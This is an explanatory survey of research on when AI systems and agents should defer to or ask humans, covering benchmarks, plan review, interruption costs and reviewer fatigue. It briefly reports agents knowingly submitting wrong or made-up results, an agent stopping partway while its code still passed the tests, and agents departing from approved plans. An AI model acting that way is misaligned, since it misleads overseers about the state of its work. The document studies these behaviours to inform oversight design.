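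**P(the right option survives) ≥ 1 − ε**

where ε is the permitted failure rate, here 0.15. The argument never assumes that the scores are accurate.

The guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same source as those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a hospital. The guarantee is also an average, so a robot with an overall success rate of 85% could succeed on 95% of easy requests but only half of the hard ones. Ren and colleagues also assume that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen action.

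In a task with several steps, each action changes the next situation, so the steps aren't independent samples from the same distribution. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one case and gives it the score of its weakest step. With a target success rate of 75%, a robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help.

But the robot asked for help in 92% of those trials. KnowNo guarantees a limit on failures, so when the language model's scores are poor, the robot has to ask more often to meet the guarantee. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, the robot needed help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with the weaker GPT-3.5. Someone must also choose ε, the failure rate KnowNo allows, and that choice should depend on how serious a failure would be.

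### Learning who is likelier to be right

A model's low confidence is a reason to ask a person only if the person would do better. In a method called learning to defer, a system trains on past cases to predict its own errors and the person's, and hands over a case if the expected improvement is large enough to justify asking. Suppose a model is right on 60% of blurred scans and a radiologist on 55%, while on scans of a rare disease the model is right 90% of the time and the radiologist 98%. A confidence threshold would send the radiologist the blurred scans, where the model does better, while a system that had learned both error rates would send the scans of the rare disease.

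The person's error rate can also change during the day. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, note that most earlier methods treat it as fixed, although people get tired. Their system uses the person's recent results to decide whether to hand over another case.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a system that learns while in use. It applies a version of the break-even condition that counts the delay to other cases in the queue against each request. The system learns whether an answer was right only if it sends the answer for review. If the model is right 70% of the time at a certain confidence level, there is a 34% chance that its first three reviewed answers at that level are all right. A system that relied on this record would stop sending such answers for review and never correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues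 prevent this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back.

Handing over a whole case can also waste information the model has. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model has a patient's vital signs and a doctor can supply the medical history. If each alone can narrow the diagnosis only to two possibilities, whichever one decides will be right only half the time. Adding the history to the model's data settles the diagnosis. A step correction or a clarification works this way, because the model continues with what the person supplied.

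### Agents that can ask

Tests of agents measure the whole decision, from noticing a problem to asking a useful question. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed, blurred or contradicted three to five necessary details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, which answers only questions that target one of those details.

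The score combines recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that hit a gap:

**Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%. The table shows the results on the database tasks, where an agent passes if at least one of its three attempts is correct.

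| Model | Passed with all details | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

On the programming tasks, the same models passed 67–85% when given all the details and 1–9% when they had to ask for missing ones. A correct result requires every missing detail, and an agent that finds each of four details 61% of the time, independently, finds all four in only 14% of attempts.

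Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. When Claude saw the instructions but couldn't explore the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Claude also knowingly submitted a wrong result in 9 of 20 database runs in which it had no access to the colleague and either pursued the wrong goal or made something up.

Newer models do much better in the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, where Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3%. Several older models also score higher there than in the paper, including Opus 4.6, which rises from 24% on both kinds of task to 38%, so a change in the test probably explains part of the improvement. The ranking gives one score per model, apparently the pass rate, and doesn't show whether the newer agents ask better questions or just more of them. Every task's instructions have gaps, so the benchmark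 also can't show whether an agent would avoid asking questions when the instructions were complete.

*LHAW* comes closer to testing whether a system knows when it needs help. Its 285 tasks also have missing details, but in about a quarter of them agents can reliably work out the detail themselves. On one set of 100 tasks, the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each 32 percentage points higher when they could ask questions, but Claude's gain per question asked was more than twice as large.

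The researchers also varied what they told Claude about the user. When told the user was waiting to help, Claude asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When told the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions, and its progress rose by 16.7 points. The extra 142 questions each added less than half as much progress, on average, as the first 124, which suggests that Claude dropped its less useful questions first.

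An agent that rarely asks for help can still appear to benefit greatly from it. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested the web agent of that name on 162 research tasks, with a language model playing the user. Alone, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks. When the simulated user had background information on each task, the agent completed 51.9% and asked for help in only 10%. When a stronger model played the user, the agent completed 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3%.

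The requests can't explain most of either gain. Even if every task with a request had turned from a failure into a success, the informed user's help would have added 10 points, less than half of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user also commented on the agent's plans before work began and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks when the agent had none.

### Training models to ask

Instructions alone may not make a model selective about when it asks for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) gave a small Qwen model clear questions about financial tables and ambiguous ones, such as a request for an amount with no year given. The model was prompted to choose between asking for clarification and answering. It asked for clarification on about 33% of the ambiguous questions and 41% of the clear ones.

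They then trained the model with a bonus for asking the user about an ambiguous question and an equal penalty for asking about a clear one or failing to ask about an ambiguous one. A further reward depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability of the right answer. After training, the model asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones.

That is a large improvement, but only about 16% of the questions were ambiguous. On the 1,952 test questions, those rates mean about 270 useful requests and 430 needless ones. Even a better-trained system may make mostly needless requests, because cases that need no help are much more common.

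Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench tasks and improved both its recall and precision. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that addressed a gap and lost 0.1 for one that didn't, so by that reward alone a question was worth asking if it had more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. A bonus for the share of gaps found lowers this threshold to about 15% in a task with four gaps. These rewards determine when it is worth interrupting a person, so a developer whose users are busier would need different numbers.

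You et al. trained three small models to weigh an expert's accuracy against the penalty for asking. On new questions with similar penalties, the models lost 59–87% fewer points through poor decisions. But they more often made different choices in situations where asking had the same expected score. One model also made worse decisions when the penalties went beyond those in its training.

Rewarding an agent for asking questions doesn't always work. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a bonus for asking the user to fill a gap didn't change success on new tasks. The bonus rarely gave the agent anything to learn from, and the agent already asked in 76% of the cases where an identifier was missing. Its main weakness was failing to identify which requirement of the task was still open.

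### The price of a poor estimate

Suppose a person has time to check only 150 of the 1,000 answers in the threshold example. If the system sends the 150 it is least confident about, 90 of them are wrong. With the first section's figures, checking them adds about 50 right answers, at $9 per added right answer. A system with no discrimination between right and wrong answers would in effect choose at random. It would send only 30 wrong answers, and checking would add about 15 right answers at $31 each. If the system were least confident about answers that were all right, the person would have nothing to correct and would change three right answers to wrong ones.

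An overconfident system can also fail to ask when it should, as in the loan example. Suppose it reports 99% confidence on the 200 answers that have an 80% chance of being right. It then puts p at 1%, below the 3.4% floor at which asking spoils as many answers as it repairs. It therefore never asks about them, however high V is and even if c is zero. At the true p of 20%, asking is worthwhile whenever a right answer is worth more than $31. If each is worth $500, not asking loses about $9,100.

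Underconfidence costs less here. If the system reports 70% confidence in the 500 answers that are actually 95% accurate, it will ask for help with them whenever a right answer is worth more than $19, although asking only pays off above $321. If a right answer is worth $50, those 500 requests lose about $1,270 in total.

The system doesn't ask for help when it is confidently wrong, so a developer can discover the overconfidence only by having people check some answers that the system would have accepted. A random 50 of the 200 answers marked 99% would contain about ten errors. Even a checker who found only 54% of them, the rate in the agent study, would notice about five. If the 99% figure were accurate, the sample would contain less than one error on average. The check would cost $150.

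## Whether to ask before, during or after the work

Even a system that estimates its errors well has to choose when to ask a person. One view is that people should settle the goal and the plan before the work begins, let the model reason and act without interruption, and judge the result once it is finished.

There are strong reasons to ask a person for corrections before or after the work rather than during it. At the start there is nothing to undo, and the person can supply what only they know. At the end they have a complete result to test or compare with the request. In the middle they have to read an unfinished argument in which many steps don't affect the answer and the model may still correct its own mistakes. Corrections can also work less well then, as happened when reasoning models received updates partway through their chains of thought.

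Finding a mistake late wastes little money if the work is cheap to repeat. In *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), coding agents added features to a web application from plans that people had approved in the agents' ordinary plan mode. A run took 15 minutes and cost $3.29 on average. Apart from the delay, throwing away a run therefore costs about as much as the $3 request in the first section's example.

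Suppose a run has ten equal stages, a mistake is equally likely in each, and a check finds every mistake made so far. If the person checks only at the end, a mistake means repeating 5.5 stages on average. An extra check halfway lowers this to 3 stages, saving a quarter of a run. If 20% of runs contain a mistake, the extra check saves an average of 5% of the cost of a run, so a $3 check saves money only if a run costs more than $60.

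This reasoning fails for actions that nobody can undo, but those seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, made up only 0.8% of a sample of nearly a million agent actions. A person could approve each one and leave the rest of the work alone.

### What only the work reveals

The main objection to asking before the work is that some gaps don't show at the start. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude missed most of the gaps when it couldn't explore the database. Detection fell least for contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones, because the conflicting details often both appear in the instructions. The agent usually found missing values and ambiguous terms only when it reached the data they applied to. The researchers designed the tasks this way, so the figures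 don't measure how common such gaps are in ordinary work.

People also change their minds. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements partway through a task.

A check at the end can also miss an early mistake if all the later work is consistent with it. The token budget in the Epoch AI pilot was such a mistake. In one of Felder and colleagues' runs, the code passed every test of the requested feature, although the agent had stopped after the server side and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

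In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that when several agents share a task, people who see only the final answer can't easily tell which part went wrong. Their tool displays the plan as a graph and lets the user run each subtask separately and inspect its output.

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. New users skip approvals in about 20% of sessions and interrupt 5% of turns, while the most experienced skip approvals in over 40% of sessions and interrupt about 9% of turns. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, though they may also take on harder tasks.

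### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of a clarification changes as an agent works. They begin with a bound on the value of information:

**VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0)·(1 − C(t))**

VOI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at point t in the run, and C(t) is the share of the work committed by then. Work is committed if it depended on a guess about the missing detail and the agent can't undo it. If an answer at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and the agent has since committed a quarter of the work, an answer now can add at most 30 points.

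The paper formally defines C as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail. This definition needs a small correction, because if the first action depends on the goal, C is already 1 and no later answer can help. The bound makes sense if C is a share of all the work in the task.

The researchers expected C to rise fastest when the goal was unclear, because every later action depends on the goal. They expected it to rise more slowly when an input was unclear, such as which file to use, because an agent can often find that out by looking around.

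To test this, they took 84 task variants with missing details from the set built for *LHAW*. They ran each variant with full instructions, with the detail missing throughout, and with the detail supplied in a message after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model usually needed with full instructions. They used three or four models and made three attempts with each, for a total of over 6,000 runs.

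The table shows how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded. The tool tasks take 6 to 20 actions, the office tasks are set in a simulated company, and the coding tasks are repairs to real software.

| Tasks | Missing detail | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
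| Tool | Inputs | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Tool | Constraints | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Office | Goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Office | Inputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Coding | Goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Coding | Inputs | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
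| Coding | Constraints | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool tasks, agents that received a message stating the goal 10% of the way through the run did almost as well as those with full instructions. The same message at 70% made no difference. This steep decline was measured on only 18 pairs of a task and a model, of which 14 succeeded with the message at 10%, 9 at 30% and 7 at 70%.

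The curve falls faster than the bound requires. By 30% of the run, an agent has committed at most about 30% of the work, so the answer could still have added as much as 28 points, but it added only 10. Much of the loss probably comes from how the agents handled the answer. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet data in CSV format, but the models produced JSON. Those that learned of the mistake 90% of the way through the run had already finished in the wrong format, though a person would probably just convert the file.

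Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through the work. The evidence from the tool tasks is thin, since the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one pair in 28. The coding tasks support the conclusion better, with 0.79 when the detail came at the halfway point and 0.63 when it never came.

Late answers still helped on the coding tasks. When the answer came 90% of the way through the run, the success rate was 0.68 for constraints (0.56 without asking), 0.71 for goals (0.46) and 0.75 for inputs (0.63). These results contradict the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Later in the paper, the researchers say that the benefit fades gradually.

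Late answers may have kept their value because code is easy to change. Knowing the goal from the start added 37 points, and learning it 90% of the way through still added 25. If the bound holds, at most a third of the work was unrecoverable by then. The curve may also look flatter than it should because some coding tasks usually took a single action, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

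Many of these differences could be chance. For example, coding agents told about inputs 10% of the way through the run did better than those told at the start (1.00 against 0.83), though this may also be because a separate message stands out more than the same words in long instructions. In the paper's significance tests, a late answer reliably helped only if it was about goals or constraints, the task consistently failed without it, and it came no later than 30% of the way through the run.

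The researchers also argue that the best time to ask depends mostly on the task, because different models' results on the office tasks were closely correlated. But the correlation would also be high if the same tasks were hard for every model.

Waiting to ask wastes some work. On the office tasks, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero at 10% of the run to 22% at 90%. On the shorter tool tasks, it rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits, because they count useful exploration as waste.

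Taken at face value, these gains imply how much success must be worth to justify a question at each point in a run. A $3 question about the goal of a tool task is worthwhile 10% of the way through if success is worth more than about $8. The threshold rises to $30 at 30% and $75 at halfway, and by 70% the question isn't worthwhile however much success is worth. On a coding task, the same question is still worthwhile at 90% if success is worth more than $12.

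### When models choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to question a simulated user, in 100 office-task sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it, so they might ask less often without that instruction.

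Asking more often was not associated with better results. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, but the models differ in too many ways to conclude that Claude asked better questions.

The paper concludes that none of the models asked at the best time. For goals, however, the evidence that early answers are best comes mainly from the tool tasks. The models chose when to ask on office tasks, where learning the goal partway through didn't help at any point. A first question at 43% may also be reasonable if the agent had to explore before it could see what was missing.

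### Approving a plan before execution

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have a plan mode for doing some of this exploration before the work starts. The agent reads the existing code without changing it, writes a plan and waits for approval. Someone who reads the plan carefully can then find gaps that would otherwise have appeared during the work.

People often don't read a coding agent's plan carefully before accepting it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who use coding agents, and six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or simply approving them. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to inspect the result. One said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved them 30 minutes later on.

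The researchers then built Waypoint, which marks the plan's assumptions and decisions and lets the reader comment on each one. Sixteen developers each planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Review and revision took 18.0 minutes on average with Waypoint and 8.2 without it, including the time the agent spent revising. With Waypoint, the developers made more requests about tests and evidence (20 versus 6) and about what the software should do (15 versus 7). They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but did not score significantly better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

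Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every result passed the tests of the requested feature. So did 16 runs with no plan, so the tests give no evidence that reviewing plans prevented mistakes. The tests did not cover most of what the reviewers added. For example, one developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with a count of the days left. A plan gives people a convenient place to make this kind of clarification.

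An agent may not follow a plan even after a person approves it. The agents followed 42 of the 51 additions that the researchers could trace, including 31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. *From Plan to Action* (2026), which analysed 21,120 runs of coding agents, also found that the agents often failed to follow their plans, although plans clearly affected success. According to *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026), it is still unknown whether the plan files that developers save with their code improve the results.

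People can also make a good plan worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), 248 people used an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, for six everyday tasks. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, correct each action as the agent took it, do both or do neither. Three of the plans were initially perfect, and editing lowered their average rating from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. When nobody checked the actions, plan editing cut the success rate on one of these tasks, setting alarms, from 95% to 75%.

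Editing did help with a flawed plan for exchanging currency. The plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. The unedited plan never worked, yet 80% to 89% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it. When people could edit the plan, it still succeeded only 10% to 13% of the time.

In the sixth task, planning a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary while carrying it out. People couldn't catch this mistake by reviewing the plan because the agent hadn't made it yet. The agent succeeded 6% of the time with no human involvement, 3% when people could edit only the plan, and 22–23% when they could correct its actions.

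### Stepping into another's reasoning

Someone who does watch the work still has to decide how long to wait before objecting. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models make this choice. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, played a student and wrote out its reasoning on a problem. A "teacher" then saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could step in once with a message.

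On 30 brain teasers, people stepped in to correct a student model 74% of the time, on average 74% of the way through its reasoning. Four larger models stepped in 94% of the time, on average 24% of the way through. On the six puzzles the student had solved by itself, people stepped in 37% of the time and the larger models 72%. The larger models were also more likely to give away the whole solution.

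The student was therefore a language model, so the experiment is more relevant to correcting a model's reasoning than its title suggests. But the 25 people in this comparison had the solution in front of them, so they could recognise a mistake much more easily than an ordinary reviewer could. The researchers had asked them to act as teachers, and a teacher has reasons to let a student struggle that don't apply to someone who just wants a right answer. Waiting also did no harm, because the student took no actions that anyone would have to undo. The comparison shows when people prefer to step in under these conditions, but it doesn't test whether their later messages led to better answers.

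The larger models' results show a risk in stepping in early. Across mathematics, code and brain teasers, 25.5% of their interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5.4% turned a right answer into a wrong one. The published rates imply that about 38% of the answers were right beforehand, so r (the share of wrong answers corrected) was about 0.41 and d (the share of right answers spoiled) was about 0.14. At those rates, stepping in does more harm than good if the student is wrong less than about a quarter of the time.

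When the same models saw the complete reasoning and knew whether the answer was right, only 1.2% of their interventions turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of that improvement must come from knowing whether the answer was right, and a person checking a real task rarely knows that. A pass-or-fail test gives them part of that information, but only after the work is finished.

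## What a request costs a busy person

The first section's example priced a request at $3, which is three minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour. But people are usually doing something else when an agent's question arrives. Someone writing a budget has to stop, remember what the agent was doing, deal with the question and then find their place again. The people who corrected word problems for MCS had none of this extra work, because checking was their only task.

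The table divides a request to check one step of a loan calculation into six parts. The times are invented.

| Part | What the person does | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Sees the message and turns to it | 5 s |
| Recalling | Remembers the agent's task and how far it has got | 40 s |
| Reading | Reads the doubtful step and the lines it relies on | 60 s |
| Deciding | Works out whether the step is right | 30 s |
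| Editing | Writes the correction | 15 s |
| Returning | Finds their place in the budget | 60 s |

The total is three and a half minutes (210 seconds), or $3.50, and half of it is spent noticing, recalling and returning. A system can reduce that half by saving up its questions and asking them together. Three separate requests like this one take 630 seconds. Three that arrive together and concern the same task take 420 seconds, because the person notices, recalls and returns only once. If they concern three different tasks, the person has to recall each one, and the total is 500 seconds.

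Saving up questions also keeps the agents waiting. How much this delay adds to c depends on how urgent the task is, not on the person's wage.

### Experiments on interrupted work

Researchers studied how hard it is to return to interrupted work long before language models existed. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether it matters when an interruption comes. They first showed 25 people recordings of computer tasks and asked them to note where one step ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moment to interrupt would be between two steps that most people had recognised, and the worst would be in the middle of a step that few people had described the same way.

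Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised short news clips and searched the web for academic publications. They did each type of task four times, once uninterrupted and once each interrupted at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment and a random moment. Each interruption filled the screen with a paragraph of news, and the student had to choose one of three headlines for it.

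The students rated their annoyance 56% higher when interrupted at the worst moment than at the best. Frustration was 49% higher and time pressure 55% higher. The timing had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly students returned to it, but the program recorded times only to the nearest second.

The experiment supports avoiding the worst moments more strongly than waiting for the best one. Of these three ratings, only time pressure differed reliably between the best moment and a random one. The design also made some of the worst moments unusually bad. In the news task, the interruption covered the clip as it played, so students missed part of what they had to summarise.

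*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured the effect of frequent interruptions. Forty-eight people, mostly German students, played a human resources manager and answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes. In one batch, the supervisor's questions were about staff, like the emails. In the other, they were unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees.

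| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People spent about 10% less time on the emails when the supervisor interrupted them, partly because they wrote emails that were 4% to 7% shorter, and they made no more errors. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. The interrupted people were also about a third more stressed, and each batch lasted only about 20 minutes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone could keep this up all day. Related questions were as disruptive as unrelated ones, which suggests that an agent gains little by asking about the subject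 a person already has in mind.

A short delay right after each interruption would be easy to miss in these totals. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes how Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University looked for one in an experiment. After an interruption of only five seconds, people took longer than normal to complete the next step of a seven-step computer task.

Judging by these experiments, returning to work would add little to c if c counted only lost minutes. Most of the burden they measured was strain, which has no obvious price in dollars. Their questions also took little thought and no memory of earlier work. Checking an agent's reasoning after an hour away from its task requires both thought and memory, so recalling the task could easily take more effort than returning to the budget.

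### Why cost rises with the number of requests

People also check less carefully as they receive more requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it acted. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

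The company published these results to support a change that replaced most of the prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had no code of their own at risk. The fall could be due to habit as much as tiredness, because people who see a long series of harmless prompts learn to click "approve". Either way, the find rate in the break-even condition depends on how many requests the person has already seen.

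Some systems that choose between a person and a model try to plan for this decline. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present FALCON, which keeps count of the cases a person has handled. It assumes that accuracy rises briefly as the person warms up and then declines along a curve:

**w(n) = w_low + (w_peak − w_low) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))**

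Here w(n) is the person's accuracy after n cases, w_peak and w_low are its highest and lowest levels, m is the number of cases at which half the decline has happened, and k sets how steep the decline is. In a session of 100 cases, with the values from one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90% and peaks at 100% after five cases. It then falls to about 96% after 20 cases, 83% after 40 and 73% after 60.

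Each case sent to the person makes them slightly less reliable on the next. FALCON learns from simulated sessions when to save the person for harder cases. One penalty grows when it sends more cases than a set limit, and another grows when it sends too few. On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than methods that treated human accuracy as constant, whatever share of the cases the person handled.

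Zhang and colleagues took the shape of the fatigue curve from psychological research, but they simulated the people. The simulated person chose wrong answers at random and never recovered from fatigue during a session. FALCON was also trained on curves of the same form as those in the test. The results show that planning for fatigue helps if fatigue follows such a curve, but the experiments didn't test whether it does in real people.

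A firm limit on each person's workload is a simpler protection. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes DeCCaF, which learns from past decisions how likely each expert is to be right on a given case. It then uses constraint programming to find the best assignment of cases that keeps everyone within their capacity.

When a person's capacity is limited, a request takes time they could have spent on other work, and that lost work counts against the request. In an invented example, Ana and Ben can each take one of two cases. Ana is right 95% of the time on cases like the first and 90% on cases like the second, while Ben is right 90% and 60% of the time. If Ana takes the first case, where she is more accurate, and Ben takes the second, they produce 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 right answers on average. If they swap cases, they produce 0.90 + 0.90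 = 1.80.

Another invented example shows how extra requests can reduce the number of errors a person catches. A system sends one person its answers, starting with the ones most likely to be wrong. The person catches 90% of the errors on a day with up to 20 requests, and each further request lowers the rate for the whole day by one percentage point. The first 20 requests contain 6 errors, the next 20 contain 2 and the next 40 contain 2.

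| Requests a day | Errors among them | Catch rate for the day | Errors caught | Errors caught if only later requests suffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 10 | 30% | 3.0 | 8.0 |

A person who gets 40 requests catches only 0.2 more errors than with 20, and with 80 requests catches fewer than with 20. The person catches the most errors, just over 5.6, with 35 requests.

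If catching an error is worth $100, the twenty-first request loses slightly more than it gains, because it makes the person less likely to catch errors in the first 20. It has a 10% chance of containing an error, so at a catch rate of 89% it adds an average of 0.089 caught errors. But it also lowers the catch rate for the 6 errors in the first 20 requests by one percentage point, which loses 0.06. The request therefore gains $8.90 and costs $9, made up of $6 in missed errors and $3 for the person's time.

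The last column assumes the catch rate still falls by a point with each request after the twentieth, but the first 20 requests keep their 90% rate. Extra requests then always catch more errors. At $3 a request, each additional error caught costs about $38 between 20 and 40 requests and about $121 between 40 and 80.

Sorting requests by suspicion can concentrate errors near the top, as sorting by disagreement between samples did on SingleEq. The experiment with paid testers is evidence that the catch rate falls, but nobody has measured the flat stretch up to 20 requests or the loss of one point per request.

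It is also unclear which of the last two columns is more accurate. The testers did worse on later prompts, which fits the last column. But a person who knows that 80 requests are waiting might hurry from the start, much as Mark and colleagues think their participants did.

### Several agents and one person

A person also gets more requests when running several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports on Codex use during a week in June. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once, and most of the rest never ran more than two. Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point that week. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of about three agents running around the clock.

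Wang, Liu and Wang model what such agents should do when each lacks one detail of its task. Their model divides time into equal periods. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the detail or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question in each.

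A failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the detail isn't in the records at all. If p is the chance that the records contain the detail (not the chance of error, as in the break-even condition) and α is the chance that a search finds it when it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

**q(k) = pα(1−α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1−α)ᵏ)**

For p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. By the sixth it is about 2%.

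Suppose an agent with these chances has no other work left. Each period of delay counts as a loss of 1 unit, an answer as a loss of 1 and a search as a loss of 0.1, and the person is available half the time. Once the agent has asked, finding the detail on its own would save 3 units, 1 for the answer and 2 for the average wait. The fifth search is still worthwhile, because a 4.3% chance of saving 3 units is worth 0.13. The sixth is worth only 0.07, so the agent should stop searching and wait for the answer.

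The greater the burden of an interruption on the person, the more the agent should search before asking. It should ask at once if the burden is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

An agent that still has other work to do can have more reason to ask early. Suppose an agent is choosing a supplier but doesn't have the delivery deadline. If it still has to calculate the suppliers' costs, it can ask the manager and do the calculations while it waits, so asking causes little delay. If it has nothing else to do, it may do better to check earlier orders first.

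Letting agents withdraw questions can increase the number a person answers, but this doesn't necessarily make worse use of the person's time. In one example, the option raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50% to 75%, because the agent asked immediately instead of searching first. The total burden still fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55 units, mainly because the task finished sooner.

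With several agents, a simple approach is to score each waiting question by its urgency and the chance that a search will answer it, and have the person answer the highest-scoring question first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score calculated from each agent's task alone always gives the best order. In their example, the person is always available and one search settles whether a detail is in the records. Each period of delay costs 4 units for agent A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The chance that the records contain the answer is 75% for A, 10% for B and zero for C. The table shows the expected total cost.

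| Agents with questions | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

When only A and B need help, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C also needs help, the person should answer B first while A searches, because A will probably find its own answer, which leaves the person free for C. A fixed score would rank A and B in the same order in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

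Calculating the best plan for many agents quickly becomes impractical, so the researchers propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy:

1. For each agent, calculate the expected remaining cost if it had the person to itself.
2. For each pair of agents, calculate the expected cost if they shared the person, and subtract their two separate costs. The difference is the price of sharing.
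3. Add all the separate costs and all the prices to estimate the future cost of any situation.
4. Compare the possible plans for the next period, and choose the one with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

For example, suppose two agents can do nothing until a person answers them, and the person is available half the time. One agent loses 4 units of value for each period it waits, and the other loses 1. The person should answer the more urgent agent first. The other agent then waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a loss of 2 units.

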